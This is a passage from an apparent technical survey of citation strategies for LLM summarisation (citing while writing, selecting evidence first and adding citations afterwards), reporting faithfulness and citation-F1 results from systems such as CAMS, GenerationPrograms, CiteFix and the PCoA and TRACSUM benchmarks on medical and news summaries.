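The cited summaries were shorter on average, at 26.2% of the source's length instead of 28.9%. For scientific papers the length fell from 6.5% to 3.5%, while for chat conversations it increased. A GPT-based judge rated the cited summaries slightly less complete (4.81 out of 5 instead of 4.93) and more concise (4.79 instead of 4.57). Overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed.

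The effect on faithfulness is less clear. AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its source, dropped from 72.2 to 62.2 with citations. Almost the whole drop comes from one set of news articles, where the score fell from 83.5 to 11.9. SummaC, another faithfulness measure, barely changed on the same articles (from 45.5 to 43.9), and three prompts that didn't ask for citations also had AlignScores below 11 there. This looks more like a measurement fault than a real increase in false summaries. On the other seven datasets, the average difference in AlignScore was about one point. When the prompts included two examples, the cited summaries scored two points higher on AlignScore and three points lower on SummaC than the uncited ones. The published tables also show identical faithfulness scores for one other prompt with and without examples, which is probably a copying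 error and another reason for caution.

Even the difference in length may not be due to the citations, because the citation prompt also told the model to paraphrase, explain why each piece of evidence mattered and rate its strength. Yuan and Zhang didn't include the cited summaries in their human evaluation, so we don't know whether readers would notice a difference.

Other experiments found larger effects. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for citations, its GovReport summaries scored 46.0 for correctness, compared with 61.3 without citations. Claude 3 Sonnet's score on the same task fell only from 70.1 to 68.4, so the size of the effect depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that writing with citations differs too much from what the models were trained on. But Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on answers with citations gave fewer correct answers than one trained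 on the same data without them. They think citation markers interrupt the patterns that the model relies on to write coherent text.

By contrast, LongCite-8B scored higher on GovReport summaries with citations (63.0) than without (54.4). But the original Llama model scored 62.1 without citations, less than one point below LongCite-8B's score with them. The training seems to have made the model worse at summarising without citations, and about as good as the original when it cites.

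## What happens when the evidence is chosen first?

In the prior-retrieval strategy, the system already has the evidence for each sentence when it writes the sentence, so it can simply attach that evidence as the citation. The full version has four steps:

1. Select the source sentences or shorter spans that the summary should use.
2. Sort them into groups, one for each summary sentence, and put the groups in order.
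3. Write each sentence from its group.
4. Attach the group to the sentence as its citation.

For the intervention in the lung cancer abstract, the system would select sentence 2, skip the sorting because there is only one group, write a line about the two drugs, and cite sentence 2. The last step only records which sentence the system selected. The citation is still wrong if the model adds something in step 3 that isn't in the selected sentences.

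### Highlights, groups and sentences

The name "attribute first" comes from Slobodkin and colleagues, who tested the strategy with Google's Gemini Pro on sets of news articles and on questions that need long answers. The model first copies out the important spans word for word. A program looks for each span in the source and discards any it can't find. The model then sorts the remaining spans into ordered groups *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ. Finally, it writes one sentence at a time, looking for a next sentence with a high probability

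*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

The model writes each sentence based on the next group of spans and the sentences it has already written. The earlier sentences help the text read well. Without them, the model gave the length of the Ohio River in two sentences in a row. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30% fitted the text better when the model could see the earlier sentences, mostly because it could refer back with words like "the couple" or "they".

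For the human evaluation, Slobodkin and colleagues used a variant that selects the evidence first, then plans and writes in a single call. They compared it with the ALCE prompt, which has the model cite whole documents while it writes.

| Task | Method | Sentences with full support | Cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Citing while writing | 89.3% | 844 tokens |
| News summaries | Evidence first | 79.9% | 75 tokens |
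| Long answers | Citing while writing | 87.6% | 2,153 tokens |
| Long answers | Evidence first | 94.4% | 48 tokens |

The citations became about 11 times shorter for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers. Support rose for answers but fell by more than nine points for summaries. Part of that drop is expected because a whole article is more likely than a short span to contain all the information in a sentence. The figures are rough because the test sets had only 65 groups of articles and 45 questions, and agreement between annotators was only fair.

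Annotators found 109 sentences without full support, but about 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlighted span or the one next to it. In one case, the summary names Obama while the span mentions only "the president". The model can include such details because its input still contains the text around the spans. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended each cited span to the full sentence, the automatic support score rose from 72.8% to 75.0% for the Gemini variant and from 48.9% to 83.9% for one small trained model. Some of the small model's gain may only mean that the entailment model handles complete sentences better than fragments.

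### Writing by program

In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) have the model write a short program instead of writing the text directly. Each line of the program builds one output sentence from numbered source sentences. It can paraphrase or compress a sentence, fuse several into one, or extract one unchanged. These operations can be nested, and each can include an instruction. When the program runs, a language model carries out each rewriting operation, given only the input sentences and any instruction. The system then cites every source sentence used to produce the result.

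In one example, the question is whether public schools should teach religion. One line of the program fuses source sentence 6, about religion and the advancement of science, with sentence 7, about mathematics and the spread of Islam, and includes an instruction to highlight the historical connection. The resulting sentence covers both points and cites 6 and 7. When GPT-4o answered the same question with citations in a single run, it put 20 citations after one sentence, numbered 4 to 23 in order.

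On news summaries, GPT-4o's citation F1 rose from 55.2% when it cited while writing to 90.0% with the programs. The share of sentences without a citation fell from 32.4% to zero, because the design ensures that every sentence has one. On two sets of questions, F1 rose by 25 and 29 points.

It is less clear whether the answers themselves got worse. On one set of questions, word overlap with the reference answers fell from 39.9 to 32.3. But a language model judged the answers about equally correct (86.7 with programs and 87.5 without), and in a human evaluation on 25 questions, the program-based answers scored higher, 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8. Wan and colleagues think the overlap fell because of style. The ordinary prompt includes a sample answer for the model to imitate, while theirs includes only a sample program. That seems plausible, and on the news summaries the overlap hardly changed.

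Programs also make errors faster to repair. An entailment model can check each operation against its few input sentences, and on the same questions only 4.5% of operations had to be redone. This added 1.8 seconds per answer and raised F1 from 82.8% to 85.5%. The comparable fix for answers written in one run is to generate five complete answers and keep the best, which increased the time from 3.7 to 30 seconds and reached an F1 of only 69.3%.

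Evidence and writing aren't completely separate, however. The model that writes the program has read the whole source, so an instruction could include a fact from a sentence the program doesn't cite.

### Can models copy their evidence correctly?

A system that selects spans by having a model copy them depends on accurate copying. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (Wright, Mujahid and colleagues, 2025) tests this on stories, legal judgments, research papers, and collections of news and conversations. The prompt asks the model to copy out up to ten relevant passages of any length, then write a summary that answers a question and cites the passages. This is technically the intrinsic strategy, because the model does everything in one run with the document still in view, but the copying problem is the same in both strategies.

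GPT-4o mini produced 8,159 pieces of evidence, and only 11% of them appeared in the source exactly as written. Most of the others were real passages that the model had altered, since 96% of all the pieces matched the source in an unbroken stretch covering at least half their length. A program that accepts only exact matches would discard almost nine out of ten pieces, while one that accepts half-matches could let through a quote with the wrong dose.

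Wright and colleagues used a language model to generate 2,352 made-up documents, with questions, summaries and evidence. Training smaller models on them raised the rate of exact copies from 5% to 82% for Mistral Nemo and from 44% to 78% for Llama 3.1 8B. By GPT-4o mini's ratings, the summaries from both Mistral models improved on all four datasets, but those from all three Llama models got worse on the legal judgments.

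The untrained models also tended to neglect the middle of the document. GPT-4o mini took a large share of its evidence from near the beginning, although the relevant material was spread evenly in three of the four datasets. This bias would do more harm in a prior-retrieval system, where the writing step may never receive the neglected part. Training on documents with shuffled sections reduced the bias in some models, but usually gave less accurate evidence than training on the sections in order.

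*SPIRE* (2026) labels each sentence, list item or paragraph and asks the model to return only the labels. A program then fetches the exact text, so the model doesn't have to copy it. However, the system can't cite anything smaller than a labelled unit.

### A pipeline built on claims

Guan's system, called CAMS, summarises several news articles about the same event. It works with claims, which are like subclaims but come from the source instead of the summary. The pipeline has six steps:

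1. A language model splits each article into about 21 claims. It rewords each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and copies out a quote that supports it. It doesn't give the quote's position, because models often miscount.
2. A program searches the article for the quote. If it finds no exact match, it ignores differences in case, spacing and punctuation and accepts the most similar passage, provided the similarity is at least 0.85. Otherwise it discards the claim.
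3. The system clusters claims that mean the same thing, including claims from different articles. Each cluster keeps the source spans of all its claims.
4. It selects the clusters that the summary will use.
5. A language model turns the selected claims into sentences, and ends each sentence with the identifiers of the clusters it used.
6. An entailment model checks that the cited spans support each sentence as a whole and every fact in it. If a sentence fails, the system tries up to two repairs, either citing a better cluster or rewriting the sentence, and then deletes it if it still fails.

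The third step compares claims as vectors, then uses an entailment model to confirm that each claim supports the other. The model is needed because "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar vectors. It checks both directions because "30 people died on Tuesday" supports "30 people died" but not the reverse. Without this check, the share of paired claims that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%.

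The selection step adds one cluster at a time. If *S* is the set of clusters chosen so far, the score of another cluster *g* is

score(*g* | *S*) = *s*(*g*) − 0.5 × max sim(*g*, *g*′)

where *g*′ runs over the clusters in *S*, and sim measures how similar two clusters are. The value *s*(*g*) comes from a small trained model that favours clusters reported by many articles and well supported by their own quotes. The subtraction penalises repetition. The system keeps adding the cluster with the highest score until no score reaches 0.6.

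Guan illustrates the result with a drug recall. Three articles report in different words that the US regulator, the FDA, put the recall in its most serious class. CAMS merges the three claims, so one summary sentence cites all three articles. The articles give conflicting causes for the contamination. The company blamed an outside supplier of solvent, while FDA investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS marks the two claims as contradictory and can report both. A language model that summarised the same articles in one run gave only the company's version.

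Guan tested how well systems find evidence spread over several articles, using 450 statements that human annotators had each linked to at least two articles. CAMS found 64% of the sources (its recall), while Slobodkin and colleagues' method found 38%. CAMS also had higher precision, 75% compared with 61%, so it didn't gain recall just by citing more. A crude control that always added a second article reached 57% recall, but only 55% precision.

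Both systems choose the evidence first, so that can't explain this advantage. It seems to come from merging claims, since recall fell to 31% when Guan switched off the clustering. Merging would probably help much less in a summary of a single trial abstract.

### What CAMS guarantees

CAMS guarantees that every summary sentence links to real source text. Each sentence has at least one cluster identifier, and a stored table links each identifier to at least one span (*k*, start, end), where *k* is the article number and 0 ≤ start < end ≤ length of article *k*. This holds however badly the models perform, because the program builds the table only from quotes it has located and deletes any sentence whose identifiers it can't read. Guan notes that any pipeline can easily have this guarantee if it forces the writer to use identifiers and stores what they refer to.

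Even with the guarantee, the span may not support the sentence. Guan lists five ways this can happen and tests the parts of the pipeline responsible for each.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The claim misstates the passage | 10% of claims lack support in their own quote, 6% after filtering |
| Decontextualisation | The reworded claim names the wrong person, time or place | 12% |
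| Localisation | The program finds the same words in the wrong place | 4% |
| Clustering | The system merges claims that differ in meaning | 3% |
| Verification | The entailment model misjudges support | No direct measurement |

For the last one, Guan reports only how well another entailment model detects contradictions between articles. About 19% of the contradictions it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 35% of the real ones. The rates in the table can't be added up, because one claim can have several errors and later steps catch some of them.

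Annotators judged that the cited spans fully supported 89% of the claims in the CAMS summaries. About one claim in nine therefore lacked full support, even though every sentence cited a real span. The share of fully supported claims was 82% for the method of Slobodkin and colleagues and 68% for a model that cited passages while writing. The timing of the citations explains little of the improvement, since a version of CAMS that added them afterwards was almost as precise.

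### The price of selecting first

CAMS needs 7 to 14 model calls and 75 seconds for a summary, while a model that cites as it writes needs one call and 10 seconds. Overall, CAMS costs about eight times as much. The method of Slobodkin and colleagues needs three calls and, in Guan's tests, cost 2.5 times as much as citing while writing. Guan considers the expense worthwhile only when someone will check the summary, as in medicine or law, because the short citations then save the reader time.

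A more serious problem is that later steps can't recover a fact that the selection missed. CAMS loses some facts even before selection, because its extracted claims cover only 81% of the important facts in the reference summaries. The final check can delete a bad sentence but isn't designed to detect a missing one. When Guan replaced the trained selector with an ideal one on a second set of news summaries, overlap with the references rose from 30.9 to 33.1. This exceeded the score of Slobodkin and colleagues' method, which had been slightly ahead.

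When too much evidence is selected, irrelevant text can end up in the summary with a valid citation. Slobodkin and colleagues argue that later steps can filter out irrelevant spans, which should make this error easier to correct than selecting too little. But their prompt for writing a sentence tells the model to cover "all and only" the highlighted text, so a model that follows it will include the irrelevant spans too.

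Selection can also separate a sentence from the context that explains it. *SPIRE* gives the example "Her notes described the Analytical Engine", which is unclear without the previous sentence about Ada Lovelace. Likewise, if the writing step receives only a survival rate for "the combination group", the model can't name the drugs without guessing.

Each system's way of dealing with this has a drawback. Slobodkin and colleagues keep the surrounding text in the model's input, which lets in details that the citation doesn't cover. Guan rewords each claim to stand alone, which is the step with the 12% error rate. *SPIRE* supplies each candidate sentence with its paragraph and heading before the model selects which labels to keep, but the model still has to select the explanatory sentence as well. Guan also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that making a model cite single sentences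 lowers the quality of its citations, because such small units break the links a statement depends on.

For a short abstract, the simplest solution may be to select the explanatory sentence too. In the lung cancer example, that means selecting both the sentence with the survival rate and one that names the two drugs, such as sentence 2. The summary can then name the drugs and cite a source for them.

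## What happens when citations are added to a finished summary?

In the post-hoc strategy, all the citing happens in the second step, after the summary is finished. That step usually works like this:

1. Split the summary into sentences or subclaims.
2. Score each source sentence on how well it matches each of these statements.
3. Cite the best match, or every match that scores above a threshold.
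4. If nothing reaches the threshold, leave the statement uncited.

Some systems have no threshold and always cite the best match. Every statement then gets a citation, even one the model made up.

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) calls this kind of search corroborative, because it looks for sentences that support the text. Contributive methods instead look for the parts of the source that caused the model to write that text.

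### How the matching works

The simplest matchers count shared words or compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. *SAFE* (2025) describes a matcher that links each sentence to the source quote with the closest embedding. This is fast, but it can't cite two quotes for one sentence or recognise a sentence that should have no citation. A second version can cite two quotes because it also compares the sentence with the average embedding of each pair of quotes. It gave better results. For an abstract of 14 sentences, it adds 91 pair comparisons to the 14 single ones.

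Other matchers use an entailment model. Running one on every text in a large collection would be slow, so a faster search often picks out candidates first. In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025), a keyword search finds 50 documents, and an entailment model then gives each a score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring document counts as support if its score is above 0.5.

A language model can also do the matching. *LCDS* (2025), which writes hospital discharge summaries, numbers the sentences of the patient's record and has GPT-4o return the numbers of those that support each summary sentence. When a doctor clicks on a summary sentence, the system highlights the supporting sentences in the record. GPT-4o determines what counts as support, without an explicit threshold.

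The model's choice of citations depends on the prompt. Chu and colleagues give the model the abstract and the finished summary and ask for the sentences that are "relevant" to the summary. A sentence can be relevant to a statement without supporting it, so this wording probably leads to extra citations.

### What a threshold does

As an invented example based on the lung cancer abstract, suppose a summary contains six statements and a matcher has found the best source sentence for each.

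| Statement in the summary | Best match | Invented score | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients received 200 mg of pembrolizumab every three weeks | 2 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Patients took 20 mg of lenvatinib once a day | 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Patients received lenvatinib intravenously | 2 | 0.81 | No, they took it by mouth |
| The control group received chemotherapy | 3 | 0.62 | Yes |
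| Doctors lowered the dose for older patients | 2 | 0.55 | No |
| The study tested two drugs together | 1 | 0.48 | Yes |

The four true statements should have a citation and the two false ones should not. The result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Right citations | Wrong citations | Missing citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The matcher scores the false statement about intravenous lenvatinib higher than two of the true ones, so no threshold can classify all six statements correctly unless the matcher itself improves.

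A high threshold seems safer when a person will check the summary. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) point out in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that readers notice a missing citation at a glance, but have to check every citation to find cited sentences that lack full support.

### When similar wording passes for support

Gao and colleagues tested PostCite, an early baseline for adding citations afterwards, in 2023 as part of ALCE. ChatGPT answered questions without seeing any passages. For each statement, a retriever then cited the most similar of 100 passages, with no minimum similarity required. The table compares PostCite with the basic ALCE prompt, which includes the passages. QAMPARI is a set of questions whose answers are lists.

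| Questions | Citing while writing: recall / precision | PostCite: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 73.6% / 72.5% | 26.7% / 26.7% |
| QAMPARI | 20.5% / 20.9% | 10.0% / 10.0% |
| ELI5 | 51.1% / 50.0% | 15.5% / 15.5% |

PostCite's recall and precision are identical because every statement has exactly one citation. Both scores are 1 if the cited passage supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't.

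PostCite's answers covered more of the correct content on ELI5 and QAMPARI than answers written from passages did. Gao and colleagues found that the text was often correct but hard to match to the retrieved passages because it didn't resemble any of them. Summaries are easier to cite afterwards because the model has read the source, which should support most of what it writes. PostCite's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well post-hoc citation works for summaries.

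Worledge and colleagues examined the wrong citations more closely. In one system, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex service then added citations, using a similarity search to find candidates. They also tested Google's Gemini app as it was in August and September 2024, when at least some of its citations were added afterwards. In a third system, GPT-4 condensed a set of quotes into an answer, and they then used a further prompt to pick the quotes that supported each sentence.

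| System | Citations with an error | Share of errors due to matching keywords |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 of 193 | 67.6% |
| Gemini | 28 of 244 | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 condensing quotes | 23 of 998 | 34.8% |

In a typical error, GPT-4 had written that plain English makes information accessible to a wide audience. One citation led to a style guide for International Organization for Standardization documents. The guide says these documents should be easy to understand, but it isn't about plain English. Other citations were related but too general, such as a source about "the hip" for a statement about one particular hip bone.

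Worledge and colleagues suggest that entailment models also tend to mistake shared words for support. Adding an entailment model after a similarity search may therefore not help much, because every candidate source the search returns already resembles the statement.

Many sentences also had no citation. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% from Gemini. One likely reason is that a single source often isn't enough. The claim that Z is the maternal grandfather of X needs one source that names X's mother and another that names her father. A matcher that tests sources one at a time will reject both, and testing every combination quickly takes a lot of computation. Worledge and colleagues recommend splitting the text into subclaims first, so that each needs only one source.

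The third system also chose its citations after writing, yet only about 2% of them were wrong, so the timing can't be the whole problem. GPT-4 wrote the text from a few quotes and the search covered only those quotes, which probably helped.

### When a paraphrase looks unsupported

Entailment matchers tend to make the opposite error and reject good evidence. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, studied this by removing source sentences one by one and tracking the score from SummaC, the entailment-based faithfulness measure mentioned earlier. When a summary consisted of copied sentences, the score depended on about one source sentence for each summary sentence. It depended on more source sentences when a model had written the summary in its own words, because each summary sentence drew a little support from several places. No single source sentence therefore got a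 high entailment score.

Three analysts also compared two matchers, one using an entailment model and the other using embeddings, on 30 sentences from human-written news summaries. The analysts preferred the embedding matches, whether the matchers returned one source sentence or three. Three sentences gave better support than one, though the extra sentences were sometimes off topic.

However, the embedding matcher more often returned a sentence that contradicted the summary. With one sentence per match, the analysts marked 10% of its matches as contradictions and none of the entailment matcher's. With three sentences per match, the figures were 10% and 7%. Many contradictions arose because the articles covered different dates and the facts had changed in between. An embedding captures a sentence's topic, so it hardly changes when a number or date in the sentence changes.

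This experiment can't show which matcher is better, because the embedding model was larger, the sample was small, and the analysts often disagreed. When they judged sets of three sentences, one analyst marked 12 contradictions, another marked two, and the third marked none. B and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023, and newer entailment models may handle paraphrase better.

In another test, they used embeddings to match sentences in two kinds of GPT-3.5 summary to supporting sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote some summaries from the full source and others by paraphrasing an extract, made up of sentences that a program had copied from the source. The paraphrased extracts were easier to match in all three datasets. For news and reports on cyber threats, the analysts found full support for at least 74% of the sentences. For messier material about disasters, the figure was 58.9%. The comparison favours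 the paraphrased extracts because the matcher searched only the extract, typically about five sentences, and returned three of them. The result still agrees with Worledge and colleagues' finding that citations are easier to add when the text stays close to a few known sentences.

### What the search cannot repair

Even a perfect matcher doesn't change the summary. If the summary gives the dose of lenvatinib as 10 mg and sentence 2 of the abstract gives it as 20 mg, a matcher based on similarity will probably cite sentence 2 anyway. A reader who follows the citation will find the error, but one who only sees that there is a citation may trust the wrong dose. A strict entailment matcher would leave the statement uncited because nothing in the abstract supports it, which is better, but the summary would still give the wrong dose.

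The search can't catch irrelevant content either, such as docetaxel in a summary of the intervention or the immune changes in the GEN0101 summary. The source supports these statements, so a better matcher will only find the evidence for them more reliably. The search compares the summary only with the source, so a separate check is needed to determine whether each statement belongs to the aspect being summarized.

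### What the strategy does well

Citations can be added afterwards to any text that has a source, whether it was written by a person, as in the news summaries that B and colleagues tested, or by a model that nobody can retrain. Adding them afterwards also can't interfere with the writing, which matters for a model such as GPT-4o. Its summaries of government reports scored much lower for correctness when Zhang and colleagues asked for citations.

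A system can also use the search to find and delete unsupported statements. *VeriCite* (2025) splits a first draft into statements, uses an entailment model to test each against the retrieved passages, and discards those that fail. This goes beyond the basic strategy because the second step changes the text. The test can remove the wrong dose of lenvatinib but not the statement about docetaxel, which passes.

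Deletion is risky when the judge is too strict. The strictest judge tested by Goo and colleagues accepted only 25% of good citations, so a system that relied on it could delete most of a correct summary. *AtomCite* (2026), which checks page citations in long documents, therefore has a rule against silently removing content because of uncertainty. For medical summaries, a visible warning seems better than deletion, because readers can't check a deleted sentence.

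### Correcting citations a model has already made

The same matching methods can repair the citations of a model that cites while writing. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports a human audit of a question-answering system at Amazon. For one model, Model C, about 80% of the facts that the cited document didn't support were supported by another document the system had retrieved, so most of these errors could be fixed by changing only the citations.

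Their method splits an answer at its citations. If a statement has two citations, the method replaces them with the two documents that score highest. They compared several ways to compute the score. One counts shared words, and another combines this count with the document's relevance to the question:

score = 0.8 × word match + 0.2 × relevance to the question

A third method finds, for each token in the statement, the token in the document with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities. It was tested with and without training on examples of supported and unsupported statements. In the last method, Model C itself chose the best document for each statement.

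| Matcher | Relative gain in correctly cited facts | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and relevance | 13.6% | 0.015 s |
| Token similarity, untrained | 3.2% | 0.389 s |
| Token similarity, trained | 13.7% | 0.389 s |
| Model C | 7.0% | 1.586 s |

For 90% of statements, matching took no longer than the times shown. Counting shared words was far faster than the trained matcher and did almost as well, perhaps because Model C kept close to the wording of its sources. The language model may have scored low partly because Model C was checking its own work, with a short prompt that asked only for a document number. The test had just 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

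Correction can also make citations worse. Model B, a newer model, cited 14.9% more facts correctly than Model C did before any correction. After correction based on shared words and relevance, its lead fell to 10.7%, so the method broke more good citations than it fixed bad ones. The trained matcher left Model B's score almost unchanged. Because the method always cites the highest-scoring documents, it drops good citations that score slightly lower and still gives a citation when no document supports the statement.

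*AtomCite* is more cautious. It first checks each claim against only the page the model cited. If that page doesn't support the claim, it searches up to two pages before and after. If it finds support there, it reports the citation as misplaced and proposes the other page. A good citation stays in place as long as the system detects the support on the cited page.

A program can repair inexact quotes in a similar way. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) have a model quote its evidence, then replace a faulty quote with the most similar passage in the cited document. They measure similarity as the number of distinct words the two share divided by the total number of distinct words across both, with a threshold of 0.7. If a model misquotes the lung cancer abstract as "lenvatinib 10 mg orally once daily", the misquote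 and the original share five of seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71, so the program would restore the real quote with 20 mg. If the summary also says 10 mg, a reader can see the mistake because the restored quote contradicts it.

The results were uneven. On ASQA, the F1 between quotes from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the reference evidence rose from 12.8% to 61.9%. Some of that gain may come from retries, because the version with repairs could also restart up to three times when its output was invalid. On a set of biomedical questions, the F1 of another small model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 28.8% to 20.9%.

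## Which strategy does best when the same system is run all three ways?

Most of the results so far come from systems that differ in several ways. A pipeline that chooses its evidence first may also use a different model, cite shorter pieces of text or check its output at the end, and any of these could explain why it does better. Three experiments come closer to isolating the strategy because each changes how the system chooses its citations but keeps the base model and source texts fixed. In all three, choosing the evidence first gives better citations than adding them afterwards. Two of the experiments also test citing while writing, and in both its citations score about three points lower than those from choosing evidence first. It is less clear which strategy produces the best summaries.

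### One model, three sets of prompts

The most direct comparison is in *PCoA*, the January 2026 version of the melanoma benchmark. Chu and colleagues sampled 152 abstracts of randomised trials from PubMed, a database of medical papers, all from the past decade and from journals in the top half of their field. A medical student went through each abstract three times, first labelling every sentence with the aspects it covers, then summarising each aspect from the labelled sentences, and finally marking the phrases that the summary reflects. The guidelines set a minimum for each aspect. For example, a summary of the participants has to give their number and disease. This produced the 1,799 reference summaries.

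Chu and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-V3 in three ways, without worked examples. In the intrinsic version, the model responds to a single prompt with the sentence numbers, the phrases and the summary, in that order. In the prior-retrieval version, it first selects sentences and phrases, then writes the summary from these alone in a second call. In the post-hoc version, it first summarizes the aspect from the whole abstract, then searches for sentences and phrases relevant to the finished summary in a second call.

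| Strategy | Citation F1 | Phrase F1 | Claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-retrieval | 70% | 61% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | 67% | 54% | 66% |
| Post-hoc | 58% | 48% | 62% |

Prior-retrieval scores best on citations and phrases, but the intrinsic strategy scores best on content. Post-hoc scores lowest on every measure, though on claims it is only one point behind prior-retrieval.

The prior-retrieval and intrinsic strategies differ mainly in the text the model has when it writes the summary. With prior-retrieval, it has only the selected sentences and phrases, while with the intrinsic strategy it still has the whole abstract. In both, the model chooses sentences from the whole abstract and lists them before writing, so the order of work can't explain why prior-retrieval does better on citations.

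That can raise the citation score even if the choice of sentences is no better, because *PCoA* counts a citation only if it supports the summary. A model given just two selected sentences will probably use both, while one given the whole abstract may cite a sentence and then not use it, as the intrinsic system did with sentence 1 in the GEN0101 example.

Prior-retrieval's seven-point lead in the phrase scores could also be partly due to its prompt. The summary is supposed to reflect the selected phrases, and the prompt instructs the model to include as much as possible from them. The references may favour prior-retrieval too, because the student also chose the sentences for an aspect before summarising them.

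The post-hoc citation score is the hardest to interpret. The second call searches for evidence that supports the summary, but the score compares its citations with the sentences the student chose for the aspect. If the summary strays from the aspect, even a perfect search loses points, as in the GEN0101 example. The 58% score therefore combines errors in the search with errors in the summary.

Chu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison, but *MAPLE*, the later revision, gives some for the same 1,799 cases. Its 95% interval for the difference between two models extends about one point on either side. If the intervals in *PCoA* are similar, the three-point gaps between prior-retrieval and intrinsic are probably not due to chance, but the one-point gap in claims between prior-retrieval and post-hoc could have arisen by chance. The intervals for *PCoA* may be somewhat wider,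 because DeepSeek-V3 ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its choice of words partly random, while the models in *MAPLE* ran at 0, which removes most of the randomness.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one model, which isn't recent. *MAPLE* tests 11 models, most of them newer, but only with the intrinsic strategy, and it no longer reports the comparison. We therefore don't know whether the ranking holds for those models, or how the three strategies would rank under the reference-free definition of precision that *MAPLE* introduced.

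### Three pipelines trained from one model

In *TRACSUM*, a 2025 benchmark, Chu and colleagues trained a separate system for each strategy instead of changing the prompts. The data cover 500 melanoma trial abstracts and seven aspects: aims, intervention, outcomes, participants, medicine, treatment duration and side effects. Mistral Large drafted a summary with citations for each of the 3,500 combinations of abstract and aspect. Two annotators, one from medicine and one from language technology, rated every draft. The 741 drafts (21%) with a low average rating or a large disagreement between annotators went back for revision, so most of the reference summaries are model drafts that people approved. In 638 cases the abstract contains nothing on the aspect, and the correct answer is "Unknown".

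All three systems start from Llama 3.1 8B. Chu and colleagues trained them on 400 of the abstracts and tested them on the other 100.

Track-Then-Sum, the evidence-first system, consists of two models, a tracker and a summariser. The tracker takes an aspect and a single sentence, and estimates the probability that the sentence belongs to the aspect. Sentences with a probability of at least 0.5 become the citations. The tracker was trained on about 35,500 pairs of a sentence and an aspect, labelled by whether the reference summary cites the sentence. The summariser was trained on about 2,800 examples to turn the cited sentences into the reference summary. In the version that Chu and colleagues used for the comparison, the summariser also receives the full abstract, with an instruction not to take new information from it.

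End-to-End is the intrinsic system. A single model receives the abstract and the aspect, then writes the summary followed by the sentence numbers. It was trained on the same set of about 2,800 examples.

Sum-Then-Track is the post-hoc system. Its summariser writes from the full abstract, then its tracker takes each sentence of the abstract in turn and estimates whether it is relevant to the finished summary. The tracker is handicapped because it isn't given the aspect, so it can't tell which parts of the summary are off topic. It is also handicapped because it was trained on reference summaries but has to find evidence for summaries the system generated.

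| System | Claim recall | Claim precision | Claim F1 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-Then-Sum | 79.8% | 67.2% | 73.0% | 74.6% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| End-to-End | 80.1% | 64.1% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Sum-Then-Track | 81.2% | 58.1% | 67.7% | 62.2% | 66.4% | 64.1% |

Track-Then-Sum has the highest F1 for both claims and citations. Sum-Then-Track covers slightly more of the reference content than the others, but its claim precision is nine points below Track-Then-Sum's, so it adds much more content that isn't in the reference.

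These results also lack confidence intervals. The test set has only 700 cases, so the intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide as in *MAPLE*. By that estimate, the 7.8-point gap in citation F1 between End-to-End and Sum-Then-Track is far too large to be chance, the 2.9-point gap between Track-Then-Sum and End-to-End is probably real, and the 1.8-point gap in claims is borderline. Retraining the same system could also shift the scores, and these intervals don't account for that.

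The large gap between End-to-End and Sum-Then-Track can't come from the order of the steps, because both write the summary first and identify the sentences to cite afterwards. But End-to-End has access to the aspect and the whole abstract when it chooses citations, while the tracker in Sum-Then-Track gets only the summary and one sentence. End-to-End's summaries also have claim precision six points higher, although both systems write from the same input. Learning to cite may have helped the model keep to the aspect, but one training run is weak evidence for that.

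The choice between evidence-first and intrinsic mattered less than training or model size. With a prompt and two examples but no training, Llama 3.1 8B had a citation F1 of 58.4% and a claim F1 of 61.3%. Training it end to end added 13.5 and 9.9 points. Switching from End-to-End to Track-Then-Sum added only another 2.9 and 1.8 points, and training took about seven times as much compute (119 GPU-hours versus 17). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 72.4% and 72.9% from the prompt alone, slightly better than the trained End-to-End system.

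The aspect made an even larger difference. Citation F1 for Track-Then-Sum was 50.1% for outcomes, 53.4% for the intervention and 93.3% for treatment duration. Outcomes and interventions often take up many sentences, which makes the right ones harder to pick. Duration is easy partly because 69% of the test abstracts don't mention it, so the system only has to answer "Unknown" for those. A developer who cares about one aspect can't assume the average ranking applies to it.

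### Where the two benchmarks agree

On content, the intrinsic strategy beats evidence-first in *PCoA* but loses to it in *TRACSUM*. The results may differ because the summariser in *PCoA* receives only the selected evidence, while the one in the *TRACSUM* comparison also receives the abstract. Chu and colleagues also tested Track-Then-Sum without the abstract, which allows a fairer comparison.

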